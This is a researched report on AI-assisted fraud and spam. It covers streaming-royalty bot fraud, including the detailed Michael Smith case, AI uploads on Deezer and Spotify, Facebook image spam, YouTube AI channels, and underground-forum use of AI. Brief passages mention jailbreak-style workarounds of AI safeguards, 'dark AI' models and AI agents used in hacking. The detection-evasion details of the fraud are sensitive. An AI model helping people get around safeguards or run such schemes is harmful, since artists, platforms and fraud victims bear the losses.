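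Journalists' numbers have a different weakness. 404 Media reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated accounts, but it searched for them specifically, so the total doesn't show what share of Instagram accounts are AI-generated. The 371 accounts impersonating CeCe Rose may include abandoned ones, and one person may run many of them. Her case also doesn't show how often scammers impersonate less famous creators, who are less attractive to imitate but have no team to look for copies.

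Official figures on losses use categories that are far too broad to isolate fake creator fraud. KVIA cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, on people over 60 who reported losing more than $100,000 to scams. Their combined losses rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. These totals include scams of every kind, but leave out smaller losses, such as $150 that a fan loses to a fake creator, and any loss that goes unreported.

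Surveys of people's worries don't fill the gap. Truță cites a Bitdefender survey of more than 7,000 internet users in which 37% named deepfake videos as a top worry about AI scams. But people can worry about a fraud they have never encountered, and a subscriber who still believes he is chatting with the creator doesn't know there is a fraud to report.

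## How are royalties and platform payments farmed with AI-made songs, videos and books?

Streaming services and social networks pay automatically, based on how often people play, watch or react to something. Unlike a fake creator, who has to persuade each fan to pay, someone who can raise that count with worthless material or fake listeners gets paid without selling anything.

### The royalty pool

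Suppose a small streaming service has $1,000 to share among musicians this month, and its subscribers have played songs 100,000 times. Each play earns one cent, so a musician with 10,000 plays receives $100. If a fraudster's bots then add 25,000 plays, the service has to spread the same $1,000 over 125,000 plays.

| | Plays without bots | Payment | Plays with bots | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
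| One musician | 10,000 | $100 | 10,000 | $80 |
| All other musicians | 90,000 | $900 | 90,000 | $720 |
| Fraudster | 0 | $0 | 25,000 | $200 |
| Total | 100,000 | $1,000 | 125,000 | $1,000 |

The musician loses $20 even though just as many people listened. The service pays out $1,000 either way, so musicians bear the whole loss.

In the United States, streaming services pay music royalties from two kinds of pool, one for songwriters and their publishers and another for performers and record companies. The services fund both with a percentage of their revenue, and each song's share depends on its plays. The songwriters' money passes through organisations such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects one type of royalty from the services. Someone who owns both a song and its recording can collect from both pools.

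The fraud is profitable because streaming services pool subscribers' money and share it out according to plays, so a bot account that plays music all day takes money paid by people who listen for an hour. If a service instead gave each subscriber's money only to the musicians that subscriber had played, a bot account could never bring in more than its own subscription cost.

### Michael Smith's calculation

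The indictment, US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an email that Smith sent himself on October 20, 2017. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, which rent out computers over the internet, and each ran 20 bot accounts on the streaming platforms. He worked out his income as follows:

- 52 × 20 = 1,040 bot accounts
- 1,040 accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 plays a day
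- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day

That comes to $99,216 in a 30-day month and $1,207,128 a year, as Smith wrote, but both totals depend on his assumptions. To play 636 songs a day, an account has to start a new one every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Half a cent per play also seems to have been optimistic. In February 2024, Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per play. At that rate, the 2017 operation would have earned just under $2,000 a day.

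At 0.3 cents per play, each account would bring in about $57 a month, several times the price of an ordinary music subscription. Smith lowered the cost per account by buying family plans. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts, and he paid people in the United States and abroad to register them under invented names. Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved $1.3 million of his royalties onto debit cards that paid for the subscriptions.

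WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the operation generated 80.9 million bot plays in one month of 2023, or about 2.7 million a day, four times the figure in the 2017 email.

### Why he needed hundreds of thousands of songs

If all 661,440 daily plays had gone to one unknown song, it would have had more than 240 million in a year, as many as a worldwide hit. Spread over 200,000 songs, the same plays come to about three per song per day, which looks normal for an obscure recording. Smith told a partner in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

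In explaining this point, prosecutors mistakenly wrote in the indictment that a billion fake plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would leave each song with only a couple of plays. The true figure is between 10,000 and 100,000 plays per song. The mistake doesn't affect the case, but the correct figure shows why tens of thousands of songs weren't enough for Smith.

Smith was a musician, but he had far too few songs of his own. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, and that October his bots started playing AI-made songs.

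Under a contract from February 2019, the company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month and gave Smith full ownership of them. It received $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater. By June 2019 Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month and said that the chief executive and the promoter were each getting 10%, which would be about $11,000. He also asked for another 10,000 songs.

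Because bots played the songs, the scheme didn't need people to like them. The chief executive told Smith in an email that the output was "not 'music,'" but "'instant music' ;)". The songs arrived with random letters and numbers for file names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artist names, such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event". In August 2020 the chief executive wrote that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and could have vocals. Prosecutors argued that better songs made the scheme harder to detect.

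### Six years of warnings

Music distributors deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services and pass the royalties back. On March 6, 2018, a distributor told Smith that one of his songs showed the usual signs of fake streaming. Smith replied that he had no intention of committing fraud and asked the company to release the song anyway. In October the distributor wrote that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal.

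Smith's bots began playing AI songs that same month. In December he told two partners that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' new anti-fraud policies. Early detection seems to have led Smith to spread the plays across more songs rather than stop, with AI as a cheap source of those songs.

In March 2019, a streaming platform told another of Smith's distributors that it believed he had faked plays. He denied it to both companies and demanded that the platform restore his music. On March 3, 2023, he promised a third distributor that he wouldn't engage in fraudulent streaming. Later that month, the MLC halted his payments and challenged him about his plays. The MLC had also questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Smith's representatives answered that he had written all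 of it himself.

At least four organisations had suspected Smith before prosecutors charged him in September 2024. A customer dropped by one distributor can sign up with another.

### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors originally charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count with a maximum of five years and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million.

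Sources give three different totals for Michael Smith's earnings. In a 2024 email, Smith claimed $12 million, perhaps to impress the recipient. The indictment alleged more than $10 million. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) gives the figure from the end of the case as $8,091,843.64.

Prosecutors wanted a sentence of nearly four years. Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time, arguing that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters and that the publicity would deter others (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). Judge John Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and on October 6 sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison.

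The defence was partly right about the harm. Spread over seven years, $8.09 million is about $1.2 million a year, while Spotify alone paid out $10 billion for music in 2024. Even if all of Smith's money had come from Spotify's pool at its 2024 size, a musician who earned $1,000 would have lost about 12 cents. But these losses still add up to $1.2 million a year, and their small size may help such schemes last, because no single musician has reason to notice the loss, let alone sue.

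Smith paid for subscriptions for his bots, which returned some money to the services. But the $1.3 million he set aside for this was a fraction of what he took out. The services also pass only part of their revenue on to musicians.

Smith is the first person convicted of streaming fraud in the United States. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, had told the court that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. Denmark had already jailed a man for using bots to play 689 tracks. He got 18 months in March 2024, which an appeal court raised to 24 months in February 2025. His sentence was longer than Smith's, although his catalogue was hundreds of times smaller. As of March 2026, nobody had disclosed whether the AI company's chief executive or the promoter would face charges.

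### AI songs on Deezer

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the most detailed figures on AI music. It has run its own detector on new uploads since January 2025. The figures separately cover uploads, plays, and plays that Deezer judges to be fake.

Uploads have risen steeply.

| Month | AI-made songs per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | about 10% |
| April 2025 | | 18% |
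| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at the peak |

The 2025 shares come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), the January 2026 figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026), and the June figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The number was still close to 90,000 a day in October, according to another Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

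These figures imply that people uploaded roughly 94,000 non-AI songs a day in January 2026 and about 90,000 in June. So AI songs have mostly added to uploads of other music rather than replacing them.

Deezer's running totals don't match its daily figures. It detected 13.4 million AI songs in 2025 and a total of more than 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference works out at about 118,000 a day for 2026, well above the 90,000 Deezer reports. Perhaps its detector also found AI songs among older uploads.

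AI songs get far fewer plays than their share of uploads would suggest. They account for between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer, and in 2025 Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays to be fraudulent. Across all music, 8% of plays were fraudulent. Together, these figures give a rough breakdown of every 10,000 plays:

| Type of play | Number per 10,000 plays |
|---|---|
| All plays of AI songs | 100–300 |
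| Fraudulent plays of AI songs | 85–255 |
| Genuine plays of AI songs | 15–45 |
| Fraudulent plays of any song | 800 |

This estimate treats 85% as the exact rate, although Deezer says "up to 85%". It also combines fraud rates for 2025 with a share of plays that Deezer was still reporting in October 2026. On these figures, AI songs made up half of new uploads at their peak but less than half a per cent of genuine listening. They accounted for 11% to 32% of fraudulent plays, so most streaming fraud on Deezer used music that its detector didn't identify as AI-made, much as Smith's did in his first year.

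The 85% figure is the share of AI-song plays that are fraudulent, not the share of AI songs. The Next Web's headline confuses the two when it claims that over half the music uploaded to Deezer is AI and that most of it is fraud. If bots play one AI song 850 times and real listeners play 99 other AI songs a total of 150 times, 85% of the plays are fraudulent, but only 1% of the songs are. Deezer says it's "evident" that people upload these songs mainly to commit fraud. That may be true, but the share of plays can't prove it. Some uploaders are probably hobbyists, and others may be hoping for real listeners but not getting them.

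AI songs do reach real people's playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI song in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The people in the 57% may rarely listen to AI songs, since having one among 2,000 is enough to be counted. Detector errors could also have raised the figure. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made songs, but at a rate of one in 10,000, about 10% of people with 1,000 human-made songs would have at least one wrongly flagged.

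### What Deezer and Spotify do about it

Deezer doesn't recommend songs it identifies as AI-made, and it excludes fraudulent plays when it divides royalties. This probably helps to keep AI music's share of listening at 1–3%, so the share could be higher on other services. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI songs used for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months. Deleting unplayed songs makes the catalogue smaller but doesn't save musicians any money, because songs without plays earn no royalties. Refusing to pay for fake plays does more to remove the incentive for fraud, provided Deezer spots them. Deezer has sold its AI-music detector to other businesses since January 2026, so it benefits when they worry about AI music.

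Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months, or about 205,000 a day. It didn't say how many were AI-made, how often they were played or how much they earned. The tactics it listed include mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, none of which require AI. Services count plays rather than minutes, so an hour of one-minute tracks can earn more than an hour of ordinary songs. Spotify's figure can't be compared with Deezer's 42 million, which counts AI songs whether or not they were spam.

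Some spammers get real people, rather than bots like Smith's, to play their music. They deliver it to another artist's profile, where fans will mistake it for that artist's new release. Spotify now lets artists approve releases before they appear under their names.

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on artists who appear to be invented people with photorealistic AI-made pictures, and by default it doesn't recommend them. The badge is based on the artist's identity, not how the music was made, so a real person can upload AI songs without one. Spotify is starting with artists whose audiences are above a certain size. That makes sense for informing listeners, but it would do little against a scheme like Smith's, which used thousands of invented artists with only a few plays each.

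### Facebook pages in 2023 and 2024

A social network's own software often finds spammers an audience, so they don't need bots. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) documents an early wave of this on 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. The median page had 71,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen had 40 million views, making it one of the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

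Many of the captions asked for sympathy or praise. Pictures of people beside cakes or carvings they had supposedly made had captions like "Made it with my own hands", and many commenters congratulated them. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, had the same caption and received 209,000 reactions, comments and shares.

Facebook had made this easier by showing people more posts from pages they didn't follow. Such posts rose from 8% of what people saw in their feeds in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Spammers no longer needed followers, because a picture could spread if strangers reacted to it.

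Pages that DiResta and Goldstein classed as spam put a link in the first comment under the picture. The link often led to a content farm full of adverts, and some of these sites seemed to consist mostly of AI-written articles. The pictures therefore drew people to adverts, as AutoBait's alarming slides did. Other pages implied that they sold the furniture or animals in the pictures. Profiles that appeared to be fake then approached interested commenters, offering products that didn't exist or asking for personal details.

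Some operators stole their pages. "Life Nature" was originally the page of a touring rock show and had about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 it changed its name and began posting AI images, and within about a week it had gained more than 300,000 followers. A booking agent for the band told 404 Media that somebody had hacked the page. Of the 120 pages, 46 had changed their names, often from names that referred to an unrelated subject.

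DiResta and Goldstein showed that spammers were reaching huge audiences on Facebook with AI images by early 2024, and that many viewers didn't realise the pictures were fake. They looked for pages that posted AI images in bulk, partly by searching for repeated captions, so their sample can't show how common such pages were. They also couldn't see what the pages earned.

The links mattered less once Facebook paid for popular posts directly. The people Jason Koebler traced in India and the Philippines were after these bonuses, which reward reactions to a post, so posters can earn money without sending viewers to another site. Facebook can also recommend a worthless picture to millions of people and then pay its maker for the attention. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in July 2025 that accounts that repeatedly reused other people's material would temporarily lose access to its payments.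 This does little about newly generated pictures, which aren't copies.

### AI channels on YouTube

YouTube shares advertising income with channels in its Partner Program. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular channels, taking the top 100 in each country. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that 278 of them published only AI-made videos. Together, those 278 channels had more than 63 billion views and could have been earning about $117 million a year.

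That is about $420,000 per channel, but it's an outsider's estimate, and a few very large channels may account for most of the money. Kapwing also picked channels that were already at the top, so the average doesn't show what a typical AI channel earns.

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels in January 2026, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. That is equal to about 7% of the views Kapwing counted on the 278 channels. YouTube can also "demonetise" a channel, which leaves it online but removes its income from adverts. YouTube does not have to show that the videos are harmful to do this.

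In July 2025 YouTube had renamed its rule on repetitious videos to cover "inauthentic content". Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* quotes a YouTube spokesperson who called this a "minor update". A year later YouTube renamed the rule again and described three kinds of material that can cost a channel its income. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content* (2026) lists them:

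- Generic or repetitive content looks as if it came from a template. YouTube's examples include slideshows and videos in which the same characters meet the same fate again and again.
- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" content relies on emotional manipulation or shock. One example is a series about animals in exaggerated distress.
- AI personas on sensitive topics pose as human experts, such as a doctor who praises wellness remedies or a lawyer who gives legal advice.

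YouTube insists that this is clearer guidance, not a new policy. Only the third category is about AI. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* notes that channels built on animal-rescue dramas can lose their income whether or not they use AI. Google's rule on scaled content abuse also applies regardless of whether AI is used.

The rule applies to channels that upload a lot of such material, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). A channel would probably be safe if it posted one cat melodrama, but might not be if it posted 500.

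YouTube is also making it harder to start earning. From February 2027, new channels will need twice as many hours of viewing to join the Partner Program (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization*). This should hurt people who open channels in bulk and expect to lose most of them. It will also delay honest beginners and may make established channels more attractive to buy or steal, as with lapsed web domains and Facebook pages.

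### The complaint from faceless channels

Many YouTubers never appear on camera and instead narrate over drawings, maps or archive film, for privacy or because the subject doesn't need a presenter. Constantin reports complaints that YouTube's efforts against AI slop are hurting these channels even when people make everything themselves, and that its recommendations now favour hosts who show their faces.

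The complaint that YouTube mistakes human-made channels for AI spam is plausible. A weekly history channel made by a person, with the same narrator, map style and structure in every video, "looks like it's made with a template". AI spammers copied this format because it was already popular and easy to automate, so human-made and AI-made channels can look alike. But a creator whose views have fallen can't easily tell whether YouTube misjudged the channel or thousands of new AI competitors drew away its viewers. Nobody has published a count of human-made channels that YouTube wrongly penalised, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

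YouTube has been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. The results may not be reliable, because the professional editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues barely agreed on which texts were slop, and ordinary viewers have less time and training. Averaging many ratings would cancel out random disagreement, but not a shared prejudice against videos that don't show a face.

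### Books and AI salespeople

Amazon lets anyone publish an e-book without an editor or printing costs, and pays a royalty on each sale. Authors in its Kindle Unlimited subscription share a monthly fund based on how many pages of their books people read, so fake reading takes money from other authors, just as fake listening takes money from other musicians.

Books by unknown authors rarely sell, so some spammers publish under an established author's name. In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman, who advises authors on publishing, found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were AI-made. Amazon at first declined to remove them because she hadn't registered her name as a trademark, but removed them after her complaint attracted publicity. The next month it limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 a year, far more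 than a human author needs, but a spammer who wants to publish faster now has to open more accounts.

People can use AI-made presenters to sell goods for an affiliate commission. They need no stock, because the shop ships the product, and no expertise, because the presenter can be made to look like a doctor. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in December 2025 on hundreds of videos on TikTok and other networks in which AI-altered versions of real doctors and influencers promoted supplements. An altered version of David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health, gave advice about the menopause.

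YouTube's rule against paying AI "doctors" would have little effect on this business, because the commission comes from the shop and the rule takes away only a channel's advertising income.

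## Who runs these schemes, and do they make money?

Most people who run these schemes seem to be small operators who earn little, though a few have made millions. The small operators rarely appear in court records, but many belong to online forums where they swap advice, sell each other services and complain about money.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how members of underground forums have used AI since the release of ChatGPT. They found that AI had helped low-return money schemes and petty fraud far more than hacking. The title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person could buy AI software that does the work of a criminal gang. "Vibercrime" is a milder outcome in which AI helps people write code but leaves criminal businesses much as they were. By mid-2026, the researchers had found hints of both but no dramatic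 change.

### What the researchers read

The data come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Some forums deal with hacking, and others with SEO fraud, romance scams or "passive income" (money that supposedly arrives with little work).

The team searched for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Extending the collection to July 10, 2026 brought the total to 175,290. The extension added about four times as many threads per month as the original period, though some of them may be older threads that the team collected late.

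These totals overstate how much the forums talk about AI. One matching word was enough to include a whole thread, and the search words included "model" and "prompt", which have other meanings. Software sorted the first batch into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of them as being about AI. The software never counted more than 100 threads a month in those 11 topics, but that count is too low because it couldn't place many threads in any topic, including 44% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

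Nobody could read all the threads closely, so the team took three samples:

- 300 threads chosen at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 threads spread across the topics the software had found
- 2,603 threads that a language model had picked out as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it

Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the threads the language model selected were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's sample would have been misleading by itself, because the other two samples revealed uses of AI far more common than vibe coding.

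Four-fifths of the threads the researchers read closely therefore came from a search for talk about coding. This makes their main finding more convincing, since they looked hardest for AI-assisted programming and still concluded that money schemes were the main use. But that conclusion is their judgement after long reading, and they didn't count how many threads concerned each scheme.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The language model had picked 548 of the 575 threads the team read from the extended collection, and at most 27 came only from the other two methods. The 2026 findings can show that something happens on the forums, but they give little indication of how often.

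### Blogs and chatbot recommendations

From 2024, forum members who ran search-spam sites complained that their income was falling. They blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries, which answer people's questions without sending them to a website. Many responded by using AI to publish more pages, to make up for the lower income from each.

This still took a lot of manual work. After Google's March 2024 update, one member asked how anybody still had a growing blog written entirely by AI. Another replied that they never let AI write a full post. They wrote each paragraph themselves and asked ChatGPT to lengthen it, and Google hadn't penalised them so far. Others found that AI-built websites looked fine but contained messy code that could confuse search engines.

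Discussion of automated articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking for advice because the method worked. The decline could also mean that many gave up, which would fit the complaints about income and the failure of SE Ranking's unedited AI articles.

By spring 2025 some forum members were trying generative engine optimization (GEO). One asked whether anyone had got ChatGPT to mention their brand. Another claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for one narrow subject, but said this hadn't yet increased their traffic. Forum members have one advantage, because AI search tools rely heavily on Reddit and members have spent years building up reputable Reddit accounts for use in other kinds of spam.

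### E-books for a few hundred dollars a week

Selling AI-written e-books about fashionable subjects such as cryptocurrency is a common small business on the forums. The seller asks ChatGPT for an outline and then for each chapter, copies the text into a document, corrects mistakes and adds pictures. Hughes and colleagues report that small schemes like this often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week.

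Suppose a seller earns $300 for 20 hours' work. That is $15 an hour, about what an ordinary part-time job might pay in a rich country, but it would be a good income in much of India or the Philippines, where many of the AI images on Facebook came from. The earnings figure may be too high, since it depends on what sellers chose to post.

Some members used AI for cryptocurrency frauds. They used it to make logos and marketing text for new coins, while bots posted messages to make the coins look popular.

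### eWhoring with and without AI

Sellers of sexual images and chat had used recorded clips and automated messages for years, so they had obvious uses for AI. Some used it to try to talk to more customers at once. Others used it to send a few customers more convincing pictures and voice messages, or to get fake accounts past identity checks.

In early 2025, one seller described selling deepfake content under a "model face", answering messages with a cloned voice and occasionally making live deepfake video calls. They had used earlier profits to buy a computer and software for this. Simpler systems worked less well, and another member said a complicated question would expose the AI.

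Few people seem to make a steady living from these schemes. In late 2023 a forum member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a successful AI influencer, 4,995 would fail. The company behind the influencer had paid for advertising and fake followers, which a beginner with an image generator didn't have. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that only a small fraction of the community earns a sustainable income from these methods.

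Forum members believe that many people who might once have paid them now talk to romantic or sexual chatbots instead, and they find customers more suspicious of automated messages. OnlyFans and its management agencies have taken other customers, and some former fraudsters now sell automation to those agencies.

Some sellers have responded by offering more human contact. In the summer of 2025, one member worked with a real woman who answered her own messages. Another member advised them to advertise that she was real, stress that no agency was involved, charge more, and let customers who complained about the price go to cheaper chatters. If enough customers are willing to pay more, cheap AI conversation will raise the value of real conversation, at least for sellers who can prove that theirs is real, though sellers can lie about this too.

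### Why hacking changed less

Most people on these forums buy or download ready-made hacking tools rather than write their own, so a program that writes code saves them little. Experienced programmers found AI useful for routine work, while beginners often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code it gave them.

Some sellers offered "dark AI", supposedly special models for criminals. The forums had many adverts for these models and requests for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one model admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

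*Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that criminals stick with what works and change their methods mainly when their income falls. It is about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. It also cites Hughes and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. But its argument fits what happened on the forums. Spammers' income was already falling when they started using AI in bulk, while many hackers had no such pressure.

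The safeguards AI companies build into their models also seem to have helped. After late 2024, members complained that tricks for getting around them usually stopped working within days or a week. In 2023, one seller charged $1 to turn a woman's photograph into a nude picture, or $75 for 90 pictures. Hughes and colleagues take such paid services as a sign that mainstream tools were hard to misuse this way. They suggest tracking the prices to see how well safeguards work.

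Safeguards probably do much less against ordinary spam. An AI model can refuse to make a fake nude image of a stranger, but there is no good reason for it to refuse to write an article about houseplants, and the request doesn't show whether the person will publish one article or 10,000.

### What changed in 2026

From January 2026, large numbers of forum members used Anthropic's Claude for programming, as legitimate software companies did. They mostly used it for ordinary code that any business might need, and beginners still struggled. Members often announced a finished project built with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was getting harder to find. In one typical thread about money, members said they did low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

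Discussion of phone farms also increased. A phone farm is a collection of real mobile phones that lets one operator run many social media accounts, each of which appears to be on its own device. Operators often combine the phones with services that send their traffic through home internet connections. Phone farms existed before generative AI, but they became a recommended method as platforms restricted how many accounts could use one device. Operators can now generate posts for almost nothing, but they still have to pay for the devices.

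Forum members also cheat each other. The researchers noticed many more obvious scams in 2026, usually fake offers to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive plans. These scams target other people who want to get rich with AI, so they don't need an audience of fans or readers.

Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that researchers at the security company Sophos examined underground forums and found that some members feared AI would take business from people who write malicious software by hand. One also complained that the products would get worse.

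### Six stages of a criminal business

Hughes and colleagues interpret all this using a model from *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which treats cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. In this model, a scheme needs certain conditions before it can start, then has to grow, and eventually reaches a limit. The table applies the model's six stages to AI search spam.

| Stage | What it means | In AI search spam |
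|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the scheme possible | Advertising networks pay almost any site that has visitors |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need skills, money or equipment | Somebody has to write the pages, which AI has made very cheap |
| Pathways to scale | The operator finds a way to grow | One template can fill thousands of pages on many sites |
| Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Google ignores most new pages, and editing takes time |
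| Weak defenders | Those who could stop the scheme fail to | Google removes many sites only after they have earned money |
| Saturation | Growth reaches a limit | Too many sites compete for the same visitors |

Unlike ordinary technology companies, criminals can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for growth out of their profits. In a blog post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the model's creators compare this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

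AI has mainly made these schemes easier to start, though many were easy to start already. It helps less with bottlenecks such as finding people to send messages to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam called "Date Bait", in which targeted social media adverts seem to have attracted many of the people who responded.

Larger operations also need people for dull jobs, such as looking after servers and accounts. *Crime is boring*, an earlier paper by Collier and others, argues that criminal businesses often hand these jobs to poorly paid contractors. Many of the people who keep a scheme running may therefore see little of its profit.

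### How newcomers use up the profit

Cheaper production may not make operators richer for long, because the market becomes saturated. Suppose adverts on pages about one subject bring in $10,000 a month, split equally among the operators who cover it. Before AI, each operator spends $1,000 a month, including a fair wage for their own time, so ten operators receive $1,000 each and break even.

AI then cuts the cost to $200 a month. It doesn't fall to zero, because the pages still need some work by hand.

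| Operators | Income each | Profit each at the old cost | Profit each at the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $0 | $800 |
| 20 | $500 | −$500 | $300 |
| 40 | $250 | −$750 | $50 |
| 50 | $200 | −$800 | $0 |
| 60 | $167 | −$833 | −$33 |

At first the ten existing operators make $800 a month each. Others hear and join, until there are 50 operators and the extra profit is gone. If each publishes 1,000 pages a month, search engines must handle 50,000 new pages instead of 10,000. Together the operators still earn $10,000 and spend $10,000.

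The early operators did make money, so their screenshots of $800 profits may be genuine. But by the time someone sees a screenshot and copies the method, the same work may earn nothing. People who judge by old results may keep joining after the fiftieth operator, and then the average operator loses money.

Outside changes can also saturate the market. If Google's AI summaries reduce the total income to $6,000, only 30 operators can break even. An operator might publish twice as many pages to get a larger share, much as the forum's bloggers did. If every operator does this, their shares stay the same and their costs go up.

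The "fair wage" in the example differs between people, and someone who can live on less can stay in the business after others have left. This may be one reason such schemes attract people in low-wage countries, though good English or an established network of sites could matter just as much.

### A few large earners

Earnings vary widely among operators. In the study of eWhoring by Pastrana and colleagues, one seller documented earnings more than 20 times the average. Michael Smith's music fraud brought in millions, and according to Manach, so did one site on Google Discover.

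The largest earners usually had assets that a beginner with a chatbot lacks. Smith had paid for thousands of bot accounts, and Brown Brothers Media bought publications that readers already trusted and search engines already ranked highly. AI supplied much of their material, but anyone could have bought such material cheaply. The accounts and reputations were harder to copy, which protected their profits from market saturation for a while.

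These examples probably make the business look more profitable than it is. Journalists look for large operations, courts deal with large frauds, and forum members tend to post their best months. Nobody has followed a random group of beginners for a year to see how much they earned after costs, so the share who make a profit is unknown. The available evidence suggests that a typical newcomer earns little or nothing.

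### Is "don't panic" good advice?

Hughes and colleagues' main advice to governments, police and industry is "don't panic". Up to July 2026 they found no sign that AI had transformed the hacking side of the underground economy. They want AI companies to keep improving their safeguards, and they consider the use of AI to harass people, especially women, a more urgent problem.

The researchers base part of their case on not finding new AI tools and guides for sale. They argue that somebody would have sold these if AI had given forum members valuable new abilities. This is reasonable, since forum members sell almost everything else. But successful operators have good reasons to keep quiet, as one forum member said of the few who do well from AI influencers. The researchers also acknowledge that some activity may have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram.

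They also took a decline in discussion of automated articles as a possible sign of success, but took the lack of talk about AI-assisted hacking as a sign that little was happening. The cases do differ, because members had reported early successes with articles. Still, the number of posts alone isn't enough to tell whether a method has failed or become routine.

Security companies give a more alarming account. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that an executive at the security company Halcyon claimed AI crime tools were surging on the dark web. A surge in adverts doesn't prove that the tools work or that many people buy them, as the history of "dark AI" shows. Companies that sell protection also benefit when customers are worried. But Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*, describes newer threat research that mostly agrees with Hughes and colleagues. It found criminals sharing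 tools, prompts and access to AI to expand familiar kinds of fraud rather than developing their own AI.

The advice about hacking may already be out of date. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that one hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The article appeared in October, three months after the forum data end. One case doesn't show that ordinary forum members can do the same, but it is a reason not to rely on a finding from July for long.

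### Groups that don't use open forums

The biggest gap in the forum study is organised groups. It covers forums that anyone can join, and a professional fraud gang has no need to discuss its methods with strangers. Lusthaus (2025) writes that many cybercriminals work in groups that resemble companies. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little insight into AI-assisted fraud against businesses and consumers, which seems to be the work of more professional operations.

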